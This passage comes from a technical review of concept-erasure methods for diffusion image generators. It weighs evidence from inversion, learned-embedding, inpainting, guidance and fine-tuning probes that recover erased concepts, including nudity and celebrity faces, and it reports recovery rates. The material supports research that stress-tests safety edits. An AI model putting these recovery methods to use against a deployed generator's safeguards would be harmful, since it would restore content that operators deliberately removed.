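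One experiment shows that the measures respond to how unusual an image is. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model with "church" erased. The recovered seed had an NLL of about 23,890, seven standard deviations above the typical value. The intact picture's seed had an NLL of 23,050, about two standard deviations below it. PSNR was 15 dB for the shuffled picture and about 26 dB for the intact one. The erased model therefore handles a church better than shuffled patches, but a model trained only on barns and town halls would probably do so too.

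The paper also reports that a single erased image has many seeds, and suggests that this makes complete erasure harder. For each of five images per concept, the researchers found at least ten distinct seeds. They searched for different latents that the decoder turns into nearly the same picture, then inverted each one. The variety therefore comes from the decoder, which the erasure methods don't edit. The original model's seeds were about as far apart as the erased models' seeds.

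### Inversion without the prompt

Using a caption makes the result harder to interpret, because most erasure methods change how the model responds to text. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) avoids this with a text-free inversion attack, which uses the null prompt both to find the starting noise and to regenerate the image. If the image comes back, a word such as "church" in the prompt can't have helped.

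Without a caption, ordinary inversion drifts further from the right path, so TINA solves the equation at each step more accurately. On an ESD model with "tench" erased, ordinary inversion with the prompt recovered the fish in 30% of cases, TINA with too little correction in 46%, and the full method in 70%. A failed reconstruction may therefore mean only that the search was inaccurate.

TINA and its successor, TINA+ (August 2026), cover twelve erasure methods between different tasks. The target pictures come from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and an attempt succeeds if a classifier finds the concept in the regenerated image. The table compares both methods with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for a prompt that brings the concept back:

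| Erased model | Optimised prompt | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| STEREO, nudity | 25% | 81% | 97% |
| ESD, Van Gogh | 32% | 70% | 60% |
| STEREO, Van Gogh | 0% | 44% | 46% |
| ESD, tench | 46% | 70% | 64% |
| STEREO, tench | 2% | 72% | 66% |

TINA+'s average success rate across eight erasure methods per concept was 92% for nudity, 90% for churches, 89% for parachutes, 79% for garbage trucks, 75% for tench and 67% for Van Gogh. After STEREO had erased Taylor Swift, none of five text-based attacks recovered her face, but TINA+ recovered it in 94% of cases. It also recovered 42 of 50 parachutes from an ESD-edited version of PixArt, a transformer-based image generator, whereas ordinary prompts produced none.

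Some of these rates may be close to the highest possible, since the classifiers miss some genuine examples. In Rusanovsky and colleagues' experiment, the classifier recognised only 78% of the tench images reconstructed by the unedited model.

TINA did worst at recovering Van Gogh's style from a model edited with STEREO. The failed images kept the target's composition but lost its brushwork and colours. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO may have disturbed the model's internal representation of the style. That would be a sign that the edit partly destroyed the knowledge, but inaccurate inversion produces a similar loss of detail. In *TINA+*, ordinary inversion with the null prompt failed to recover the target faithfully even on the unedited model.

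The CVPR paper calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. It did not test the method on a network that lacked that knowledge.

### The random-network control

*TINA+* supplies that check. Its researchers replaced the trained denoising network with one whose weights were random, then tried to recover 50 images for each of two concepts. This network had learned nothing about Van Gogh, Taylor Swift or anything else, so every success is a false positive:

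| Method, on a random network | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion, null prompt | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, starting from a noised image | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA recovered Van Gogh's style from a random network more often (60%) than from a model erased by STEREO (44%). It succeeded 70% of the time on the model erased by ESD, which is only five more images out of 50 than on the random network. TINA therefore can't be used to determine whether the erased models kept or lost their knowledge of Van Gogh.

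The earlier extreme case, a network that always predicts zero noise, shows how false positives arise. The seed for that network is a faint copy of the picture. That seed's NLL would be close to the zero vector's 15,056, so density alone would rate it far more probable than typical noise.

Trained networks also leave traces of the picture in the recovered noise. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) found that noise recovered from sketches differs noticeably from standard Gaussian noise and produces sketch-like images even with a prompt for a photo. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, uses inversion as one of its tests because the recovered noise "inherently preserves concept-related information". In one version of the test, a different model with the same architecture recovers the noise, and the erased model only does the sampling. If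 a church appears, some of the information about it may have come from the other model through the noise.

*There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) traced much of this problem to the first steps of inversion, where the picture is still almost clean and the recovered noise is inaccurate. Replacing those steps with ordinary random noise made the seeds less dependent on the picture. TINA+ makes a similar change at the start. On the random network, this alone cut false positives to 28% and 60%, still far too many for a reliable test.

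### How the energy test works

The other addition in TINA+ is a check on the squared length of the latent, which the paper calls its energy. Adding noise to a picture changes the energy in a predictable way. With $D=16{,}384$ values, the expected energy at noise level $t$ is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

As $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero, the latent's energy should move from its clean value to $D$. The clean value is lower than $D$ in practice, so the energy should rise. It roughly did during inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it fell on the random network, as expected if inversion were mainly shrinking the picture.

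TINA+ divides the gap between actual and expected energy by the standard deviation for genuinely noised copies of the picture:

$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2$$

The search penalises a path when $r_t$ falls below −10. This penalty changes the path during the search instead of rejecting it afterwards. With the penalty, the search no longer finds a seed that returns the target on the random network.

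The threshold is loose. At the highest noise level, the squared length has a standard deviation of about 181, and the penalty begins only when the squared length falls below roughly 14,600, a length of 121 instead of 128. Too much energy is not penalized, so at this level the test is in effect a one-sided version of the NLL comparison. It has the same weakness, because a church photograph rescaled to length 128 would pass. *TINA+* acknowledges that the energy condition is weak and does not require the latents to follow the full Gaussian distribution.

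Even so, TINA+ produced no false positives in 100 attempts on the random network, while its success rates on the erased models mostly stayed high. This is good evidence that the erased models can still process pictures of the target in an orderly way, with about the right amount of noise at each level, which a random network can't do for pictures of anything. But to show that the erased models retain knowledge of churches, the test would also have to fail on a competent model trained without pictures of them.

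### A competent model that never saw the concept

It probably would not fail, because any well-trained denoising network has learned to predict noise of about the right magnitude and should do so reasonably well even for unfamiliar pictures. Inversion would then raise the energy roughly as expected, and the penalty would rarely apply.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, provide the closest evidence. They took a diffusion model trained only on dog faces and inverted pictures of other things, using ordinary deterministic inversion without changing the weights. For each kind of picture, they measured the average error of the reconstruction and the distance between pairs of seeds. They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell the seeds apart from those of dogs:

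| Pictures | Reconstruction error | Distance between seeds | Accuracy in telling seeds from dog seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 | 607.4 | n/a |
| Human faces | 0.073 | 611.4 | 97% |
| Churches | 0.074 | 609.9 | 99% |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 611.2 | 99% |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 612.4 | 100% |

The dog model reconstructed churches almost exactly as well as dogs, and galaxies slightly better. The distances and angles between the seeds imply that church seeds had about 95% of the energy of genuine noise, compared with 94% for dog seeds. A test based on final energy would therefore provide no grounds for accepting the dogs and rejecting the churches.

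These results make it hard to assume that a good reconstruction with normal energy requires prior knowledge of the concept, but they are not a direct test of TINA+. The dog model works on pixels, not compressed latents, and takes no prompts. Zhu and colleagues measured pixel error instead of using a classifier to identify the pictures, and the TINA+ search might behave differently.

Church and dog seeds have nearly the same length, yet a linear classifier tells them apart 99% of the time, so their energy captures little of what distinguishes them. This also weakens another argument in *TINA+*, which maps the seeds of four erased objects onto two dimensions. The seeds do not form visible groups by object, but the ESD models' internal activations do, which the paper takes as a sign that the seeds activate retained knowledge. But a two-dimensional map can miss differences that a linear classifier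 would find, so the activations may partly reflect information already in the seeds. A network that had never seen a fish or a truck might also respond differently to the two.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments show a difference between reconstructing an image and having learned to generate it. The dog model produces only dogs from fresh random noise. When they used it to reconstruct a human face, the picture became more like a dog as they added more randomness to the sampling. An exact seed can lead a model to an image it would otherwise almost never produce, but that result is easily disrupted. A model that still assigns a substantial probability to churches should be more likely to return to some church after a small disturbance.

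Researchers could run the missing control, at least for art, by testing TINA+ on Blank Canvas Diffusion, the model trained almost entirely on photographs, with the same Van Gogh pictures. They would first need to check that the model's autoencoder can reproduce those pictures. If the success rate were also about 60%, TINA+'s result on the ESD model would not be evidence of retained knowledge of Van Gogh. If the rate were near zero, that result would be much stronger evidence that the style had survived the edit.

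## Does the concept return when inputs or sampling change?

Concepts erased with UCE or ESD often return when a tester changes the text embedding, supplies part of the picture or alters the sampling procedure, but concepts erased with gradient ascent rarely do. Most of the evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated more than 100,000 images to test the results. Their tests leave the erased model's weights unchanged.

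The table covers the ten objects and gives the percentage of images in which a ResNet-50 classifier's top prediction was the erased object. The unedited model scores about 78% when prompted with the object's name.

| Erased with | Object's name | Learned embedding | Optimised prompt | Inpainting | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
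| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

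The scores also depend on how strong each edit was. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, for example, while its inventors used 1,000. They also chose the null prompt as the anchor for UCE, which affects how to read some of the results below.

### Learned text embeddings

Textual inversion is the search that failed to produce Van Gogh's style in Blank Canvas Diffusion. It minimises the ordinary denoising loss on pictures of the concept by changing only the vector $v$ of a made-up word:

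$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,v)\big\|^2$$

For each concept, Lu and colleagues trained the new words on 100 pictures for 3,000 steps. With these words, UCE models generated the object in 71.2% of images and ESD-x models in 65.9%, not far below the unedited model's rate with the real name. The rate was 31.8% for ESD-u and 0.6% for gradient ascent.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues had already used this search in 2023, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. It raised the average recognition rate from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD, from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE and from 0.04% to 45.5% for concept ablation. They suggested that the methods perform a kind of "input filtering", which blocks the concept's name and related prompts, while other embeddings can still produce the concept.

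Two of the seven tested methods, negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion, intervene only during sampling, so the model keeps its knowledge. Embeddings learned through textual inversion raised the recognition rates for these methods to 76.2% and 79.5%, close to the unedited model's 77.9%. Textual inversion can therefore fully recover a concept the model still knows, but it doesn't always do so. UCE changes only how text reaches the image generator, yet its recognition rate rose to only 59.4%. One possible reason is that textual inversion changes a word's vector before the text encoder processes it, and the encoder may be unable to produce the vector that the edited layers need. ESD's rate of 60.1% is thus compatible with no loss of knowledge.

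Recovery rates differ widely between objects, which the averages don't show. After erasure with another method, Forget-Me-Not, the search recovered no churches or English springer spaniels but recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images. Cassette players stayed below 10% for every method because the unedited model scores only 6.4% on them.

A search might also create a concept that the model never learned. To check this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all the classes and one with a class left out. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing class. It also worked worse on concepts that were probably absent from Stable Diffusion's training data than on well-represented ones. These controls suggest that much of a recovered concept comes from the weights, though an experiment with digits can't show how well a search could build a concept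 like a church from related concepts like town halls and towers.

The search itself also contributes to the recovery. With a learned embedding, ESD models produced recognisable churches in 87.4% of images, compared with 79.6% for the unedited model given the word "church". In a study, 50 participants also rated recovered art styles as closer to the artist's work than the unedited model's images. An embedding fitted to an artist's pictures can apparently specify the style more precisely than the artist's name does, so a recovery rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the knowledge survived.

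After erasure by gradient ascent, learned embeddings recovered the object in 0.6% of images, while optimised prompts, which come from a different kind of search, recovered it in 6.5%. Optimised prompts also did better on task-vector models, so the learned-embedding search evidently missed some text inputs that work. On the other five methods, optimised prompts did worse than learned embeddings.

### Filling in a missing part

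For the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues took images of the concept generated by the original model, covered a central square and had each erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the original model. Even the model erased with gradient ascent scored about a hundred times higher on this probe than when prompted with the object's name.

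Most of that score probably comes from the part of the picture that the erased model did not draw. The square covers 225 × 225 pixels of a 512 × 512 picture, or 19% of the area, and the classifier judged the whole picture. A parachute with a patch of empty sky in the middle may still be recognisable from its edges and lines.

To interpret these percentages, we would need the score for pictures in which something irrelevant fills the hole. If that score were 60%, gradient ascent would be less than 2 points above it, out of a possible 18, and UCE would be 9 points above it. If it were 50%, gradient ascent would have kept over 40% of the original model's advantage over that score.

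Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second measurement by computing CLIP similarity between the concept's name and only the area inside the square. In the workshop paper, gradient ascent averages 23.9, task vectors 24.8 and ESD-u 25.9, against 30.2 for the original model. From these scores, Lu and colleagues conclude that the destructive methods fill holes worst and that this supports dividing erasure into two kinds. In the later version, however, ESD-u averages 23.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and task vectors 25.9, so one of the two versions has probably mixed up the columns. If the later version is right, ESD-u fills the hole worst of the three, although Lu and colleagues class it as avoidance.

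### Finishing an image that the original model began

In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. After five steps by the original model, UCE models produced the object in 42.7% of images and gradient-ascent models in 1.1%. After ten steps, the rates were 62.1% and 3.2%.

The original model contributes more than the number of steps suggests. After five steps, the latent is still mostly noise, and the image is at roughly an eighth of its full strength. After ten steps, it is at about a fifth. But coarse content forms at these high noise levels, so the original model may already have produced something shaped like a church, which the erased model then only has to continue.

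If UCE's edit worked perfectly with the null prompt as anchor, the word "church" would now have the same effect as no prompt. UCE's 42.7% would then be roughly the rate at which the original model finishes such an image without a prompt. Running the original model without a prompt from the same starting points would show whether the UCE model had lost anything.

ESD's result is more surprising, because a perfectly trained ESD model would push the image away from the concept at every remaining step. Yet ESD-x finished the object in 37.8% of cases after five steps and 54.8% after ten. This is likely because ESD soon trains mostly on replacement images, so the model has little training in turning a half-formed church into something else. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude from the probes that use the original prompt that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u models still encode the concept and only weakly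 guide away from it.

This probe separates the methods most clearly. Gradient ascent's 1.1% is good evidence that the edit changed how the model processes images of the concept, because the original model had already supplied a promising start. However, general damage could also stop a model from finishing an image, and the gradient-ascent models draw unrelated objects recognisably in only about half of attempts, even when prompted by name. A useful control would be to have the original model start an image of an unrelated object and the gradient-ascent model finish it.

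### Adding noise during sampling

The noise probe uses the concept's ordinary name and changes only the sampler, in the hope that extra noise will push the path back towards the concept. At each step, the sampler combines the model's current estimate of the clean latent, $\hat z_0$, with some of the predicted noise and some fresh noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{\big|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\,\sigma_t^2\big|}\;\epsilon_\theta+\eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

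At $\eta=0$ there is no fresh noise. At $\eta=1$ the fresh noise exactly replaces the variance that the middle term leaves out, so the total is $1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, which is the variance the network was trained on. Above 1, the latent has excess variance of $\eta(\eta-1)\sigma_t^2$ if the expression between the bars is positive. At 1.85, the highest setting in the experiment, the excess is about $1.6\,\sigma_t^2$ per step.

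With this probe, ESD-x models generated the object in 30.7% of cases, ESD-u models in 27.7% and UCE models in 21.9%. But each case involved 24 images made with different noise settings, and the classifier judged only the one that CLIP rated most similar to the concept's name.

Selecting from 24 attempts can make a rare success look common. ESD-u models draw the object in about 1% of images when prompted by name. At that rate, 24 independent attempts would include at least one success 21% of the time, not far below the 27.7% that the probe achieved. For UCE, which starts from 4.4%, the same calculation gives 66%, three times the probe's result on UCE. That figure assumes that successes are spread evenly over the ten objects, which is unlikely because churches and garbage trucks accounted for nearly all of UCE's failures to erase in the 2023 experiments. Even so, selection may explain much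 of the increase. A fair control would run the ordinary sampler with 24 different seeds and use CLIP to select from those images too.

The extra noise also looks less important when compared with samplers that add the normal amount. Two of these samplers produced the object in 17% to 18% of cases for UCE, 20% to 21% for ESD-x and 13% to 14% for ESD-u. With extra noise, the rate was above the higher of those two by about 4 percentage points for UCE, 10 for ESD-x and 14 for ESD-u.

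Adding noise sometimes recovers an individual concept when other probes fail. Lu and colleagues show UCE and ESD models generating churches with added noise after learned embeddings and optimised prompts had both failed to recover them. In the 2023 experiments, however, learned embeddings recovered churches in more than 80% of images from models erased with either method. The failures therefore seem to come from those particular searches and do not show that text inputs can't recover churches from such models.

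### Steering with a separate classifier

Instead of hoping that noise will push the image into the right region, a tester can steer it there. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the probability $f(z_t,t)$ that a noisy latent contains the target concept. They trained it on several noisy copies of each example and favoured high noise levels. During sampling, they shift the latent at every step in the direction that raises this probability:

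$$z_t\;\leftarrow\;z_t+s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log f(z_t,t)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the current noise level and $s$ sets the strength, for which they searched over 24 values. The table shows how often the object returned with this guidance, alone and combined with extra noise:

| Erased with | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance and noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
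| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vectors | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The combined probe brought UCE almost back to the unedited model's level. The probe did slightly better than learned embeddings, even though the prompt still contained the name that UCE had redirected.

Some of the information about the object comes from the classifier, which was trained on examples of it. But the classifier supplies only a direction for shifting the latent, and the erased model still has to turn the shifted latent into a convincing picture. Gradient ascent's low scores suggest that the classifier cannot produce the object alone, though this evidence is weaker because the gradient-ascent models were also damaged in other ways. The best comparison would be a model trained without the object, which could show how often a working denoiser generates an unfamiliar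 object when the classifier guides it.

### How the replacement images change

The remaining probe, concept tracing, tracks how the images a model generates from the concept's name change as the edit becomes stronger. It does not try to bring the concept back. Lu and colleagues generated 25 images per concept at each stage and converted them into CLIP vectors. They measured how far the average vector had moved from the original model's average and how widely the individual vectors scattered around it.

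Gradient ascent moved the images steadily away from the original concept, but they remained tightly clustered. For English springers, the model ended up generating one distinctive kind of dog, even when the researchers used other probes to recover the breed. With ESD, the distance soon levelled off while the scatter grew, as the images came to resemble those the model generates without a prompt. Task vectors also moved the images steadily away, with more scatter than gradient ascent but less than ESD.

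Lu and colleagues interpret a consistent replacement as a sign that the concept was destroyed. If a word still steers sampling towards springer spaniels but the model can no longer generate them, sampling should keep producing the most likely similar thing, such as another dog.

The training objectives could produce much of this pattern whatever happened to the model's knowledge. ESD has a fixed target, and once the predictions are close to it, further training changes little. Gradient ascent has no minimum, so the images can keep changing as long as training continues. For task vectors, the strength setting multiplies the change in the weights. We would therefore expect a steady drift or an early plateau from the losses alone. Tight clustering is harder to explain this way, but general damage to the model might cause it by limiting the variety of images it can produce.

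To test whether these "memory sinks" existed before the edit, Lu and colleagues ran textual inversion for each one on both the original and the edited model. The table shows how far the resulting images lay from the replacement, so lower numbers mean a closer match:

| Erased concept | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 4.79 | 6.12 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| English springer | 2.58 | 6.81 |
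| Garbage truck | 2.76 | 3.87 |

They describe the two models as comparable, but the original model matched the replacement more closely in three of the four cases, by a large margin for English springers. This is odd, because the edited model readily generates the replacement when given the erased concept's name. A likely explanation is that textual inversion works less well on the edited model. If so, the same problem could lower the recovery rates for erased concepts, and gradient ascent's 0.6% would be weaker evidence of destruction than it appears.

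### Where the probes disagree

UCE and RECE are known to change only how text reaches the image generator, so a probe that reliably detects retained knowledge should give high scores for both. Learned embeddings do, at 71.2% for UCE and 58.2% for RECE, and completion after ten steps does reasonably well, at 62.1% and 45.4%. Optimised prompts recovered the concept from RECE in only 7.2% of images, close to the 6.5% for gradient ascent. That probe alone would make RECE look like one of the most destructive methods, although RECE only makes the concept harder to reach with words.

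STEREO looks destructive on more of the probes. It resists learned embeddings about as well as task vectors do and has the lowest score of any method on optimised prompts. When the original model runs the first five steps, STEREO finishes the object in only 3.2% of cases, but the rate rises to 21.2% when the original model runs the first ten. Classifier guidance combined with noise gives a similar rate of 20.3%. The erased model evidently retains some ability to draw the object, but it does so only with substantial help.

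Task vectors show almost the reverse pattern. They hold up well against half-finished images, with the object returning in 6.1% of cases after ten steps, but classifier guidance recovers it in 30.2%. Guidance has to overcome any reduction in the object's likelihood that the edit achieved, so this rate suggests that the reduction was far from complete.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for why gradient ascent and task vectors resist text-based probes. Both methods train on pictures of the concept, so their effect may depend less on the wording of the prompt. STEREO trains against text embeddings and resists these probes just as well, so training on pictures is not the only way to resist them. But STEREO does much worse than task vectors when the tester provides a half-finished picture. The kind of input a method was trained on may therefore be a better predictor of which probes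 it withstands than its classification as avoidance or destruction.

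## What does further training reveal?

Erased concepts often return when someone trains the erased model further, but what this reveals depends on the training pictures. If the erased concept is churches, pictures of churches supply the missing information, so recovery indicates retained knowledge only if it is faster or more complete than in a never-trained model. If training on pictures of trout and roses brings churches back, most of the information must already have been in the weights, because those pictures contain almost none about churches.

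### Training on pictures of the concept

*Erased or Dormant?* tried two kinds of further training on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that ESD and UCE had edited. DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of an object, paired with a made-up word. Reverse guidance turns ESD's objective around and trains the model to push its noise prediction towards the object's name. The table gives the average share of images in which a ResNet-50 classifier recognised the erased object, over ten objects:

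| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reverse guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

The paper's text gives 59.0% for the last figure, but its results for the ten objects average 48.8%. Recovering one object took four to six minutes on a single graphics card. The paper concludes that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them.

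The DreamBooth results only weakly support that conclusion, because people normally use DreamBooth to teach a model something new, such as what their own dog looks like. Blank Canvas Diffusion likewise learned painters' styles from a few dozen examples after training on almost no art. DreamBooth can also fail when the knowledge is clearly present. The model edited with UCE to erase golf balls still drew them in 68.5% of images, but in only 15% after DreamBooth training on golf balls.

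Reverse guidance almost completely restored the objects that ESD had erased, but the paper's formula leaves unclear whether the original or the erased model supplies the push towards the object's name. If the original model does, the training copies the knowledge back from it, and the recovery doesn't show what the erased model kept. If the erased model does, the recovery is hard to explain, because its prediction points away from churches, and amplifying it should make them even rarer.

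The paper also proposes a formal criterion: an erasure is not genuine if a small change to the weights, together with an altered prompt, gives the concept a probability above zero. Diffusion models start from Gaussian noise, which gives practically any image some tiny probability, so a never-trained model would fail it too.

*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recovered several erased concepts at once, using only three pictures of each. It tested three erasure methods that edit the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by formula: UCE, RECE and SPEED. In one experiment, which erased English springers, French horns, golf balls and parachutes together, recovery raised the average recognition rate from 0.05% to 97% for UCE, from 0% to 86.5% for RECE and from 11% to 99% for SPEED. The original model's rate was 97%.

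These rates are partly due to selection, because a separate classifier checks each result during sampling and accepts it only if the target is the most probable concept. Without this check, the rate in another experiment fell from 95.8% to 78.2% for parachutes and from 69.6% to 36.2% for tench. LURE also doesn't include a never-trained model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the three pictures.

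### Why slow recovery is ambiguous

Fast recovery suggests that a model retained the knowledge, but slow recovery does not necessarily mean that the knowledge is gone. UCE is a useful test case because its edit is known to leave the image generator's knowledge in place. When Sun and colleagues used plain fine-tuning, without LURE's additions, on three erased concepts together, parachutes returned in 69.4% of images, but tench in only 13.2% and springers in 9.6%. The model was evidently UCE's, since the scores for the full method match those reported for UCE elsewhere in the paper. Someone who saw only the result for springers might have wrongly concluded that UCE had removed the model's knowledge of them.

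Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, propose ease of recovery as a measure of how deeply a model has forgotten. They fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a small set of nude images, expanded with variations that they made from the originals. They then counted how many of a set of I2P prompts produced detectable nudity. The original model scored 100% on this set. The last two columns give the FID on everyday captions, which was 17.0 for the original model:

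| Erased with | Nudity before | Nudity after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4% | 68.3% | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| UCE | 21.8% | 36.6% | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 24.7% | 19.2 | 25.2 |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 7.0% | 233.2 | 59.0 |
| Scissorhands | 0% | 0% | 129.3 | 117.8 |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish "short-term" forgetting, which a little training reverses, from "long-term" forgetting, which is harder to reverse. They suggest that short-term forgetting hides a concept, while long-term forgetting changes the underlying representations. But nudity returned much less after UCE than after ESD, although UCE cannot have changed how the generator processes images. Nudity also returned in only a quarter of cases after AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder and so should leave all of the image generator's knowledge intact.

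Models erased with EraseDiff and Scissorhands best resisted recovery of the erased concept, but they had also become bad at generating images of any kind. Training the EraseDiff model on nude images improved its everyday pictures, lowering their FID from 233 to 59. Such a model may need to relearn how to generate images in general before anyone can tell whether it retains a particular concept.

### The relearning curve that would separate the accounts

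A tester could use relearning speed to help tell whether erasure destroyed a model's knowledge of churches or only taught the model to avoid drawing them. The tester would train the erased model and a closely matched model that had never been trained on churches, using the same church pictures in the same order. At regular intervals, the tester would measure how often each model draws a recognisable church, and would repeat the experiment with different numbers of pictures.

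The quantity $N_\tau$ from the relearning definition, the number of church pictures a model needs, also gives a measure of how much the erased model saves:

$$\text{saving}=1-\frac{N_\tau(\theta_{\text{erased}})}{N_\tau(\theta_{\text{never-trained}})}$$

If the never-trained model needs 400 pictures to learn churches and the erased model needs 100, or 75% fewer, the erased model must have started with something useful. That might not be knowledge of churches, because the edit could have made the model better at learning in general. The tester should therefore also teach both models an object that neither has seen, and check that they learn it equally fast.

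A saving near zero would be harder to interpret. An erased model may have to unlearn an active push away from churches before it can draw one, which could cancel any advantage from its remaining knowledge. Testing a UCE model could show how large this effect is, because any shortfall in its saving must come from the edit and not from missing knowledge in the generator.

No published study appears to have tested whether an image generator relearns an erased concept faster than a model never trained on it, but researchers have made this comparison for language models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation, produces a model that relearns the unwanted abilities about as fast as one trained from scratch on filtered data. The experiment would also be practical for small image models. The SalUn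 study already had a CIFAR-10 model retrained without airplanes and several models with airplanes erased, so the only remaining step would have been to train them all on airplanes and compare their progress.

### Training on unrelated pictures

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that erased concepts can return after ordinary fine-tuning on other subjects, an effect they call concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one task they erased 100 celebrities, then fine-tuned on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. In another they erased automobiles, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on 40 generated pictures of eight other subjects, including trout, roses and lobsters. The table shows how often classifiers recognised the erased concepts before and after this training:

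| Erased with | Celebrities before | Celebrities after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Some of these erasures, such as SalUn's on objects, had largely failed to begin with. EraseDiff's result is the most striking, because EraseDiff had passed the standard test almost perfectly. Forty pictures of things like fish and flowers can't teach a network what cars, ships and birds look like. Pictures of ten celebrities can improve a model's faces, but they can't supply the features of a hundred others. These results are much stronger evidence of retained information than anything DreamBooth can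 provide.

Other concepts returned less completely. Unrelated fine-tuning brought Iron Man back in 10% of images after erasure with ESD and in 37% after erasure with EraseDiff. As in version 1.4, erased concepts also returned in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the rate for celebrities erased with ESD rose from 29% to 93%, while the rate for those erased with UCE stayed below 1%. Occasionally an erased object appeared when the prompt named something else, such as an automobile in place of an airplane, but this happened in less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method.

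UCE's resistance to further training is another negative result that does not show the knowledge was destroyed. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE is robust because its formula maps the target's vector directly to a more general concept. When they fine-tuned all the weights of UCE models, or only the cross-attention layers, the erased celebrities still returned in at most 0.4% of images on average. Training on other people's names provides little training signal to change how the model handles the erased names, regardless of what knowledge remains in the generator.

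George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, using more carefully screened pictures. To test an erasure of "golf ball" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they fine-tuned the model on ten other concepts, one after another, from golf clubs to piano keyboards, with 50 pictures of each. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that contained golf balls.

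The original model drew recognisable golf balls in 98% of images. For ESD-u, the rate was 0% after erasure, 34% after training on four of the concepts and 54% after all ten. SalUn went from 0% to 46%, MACE from 0% to 15% and UCE from 1% to 11%. Receler, another erasure method, reached only 4%. Concept ablation went from 63% to 96%, but the original erasure had hardly worked. *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports a separate test in which dogs appeared in every image from an ESD model, up from 18%.

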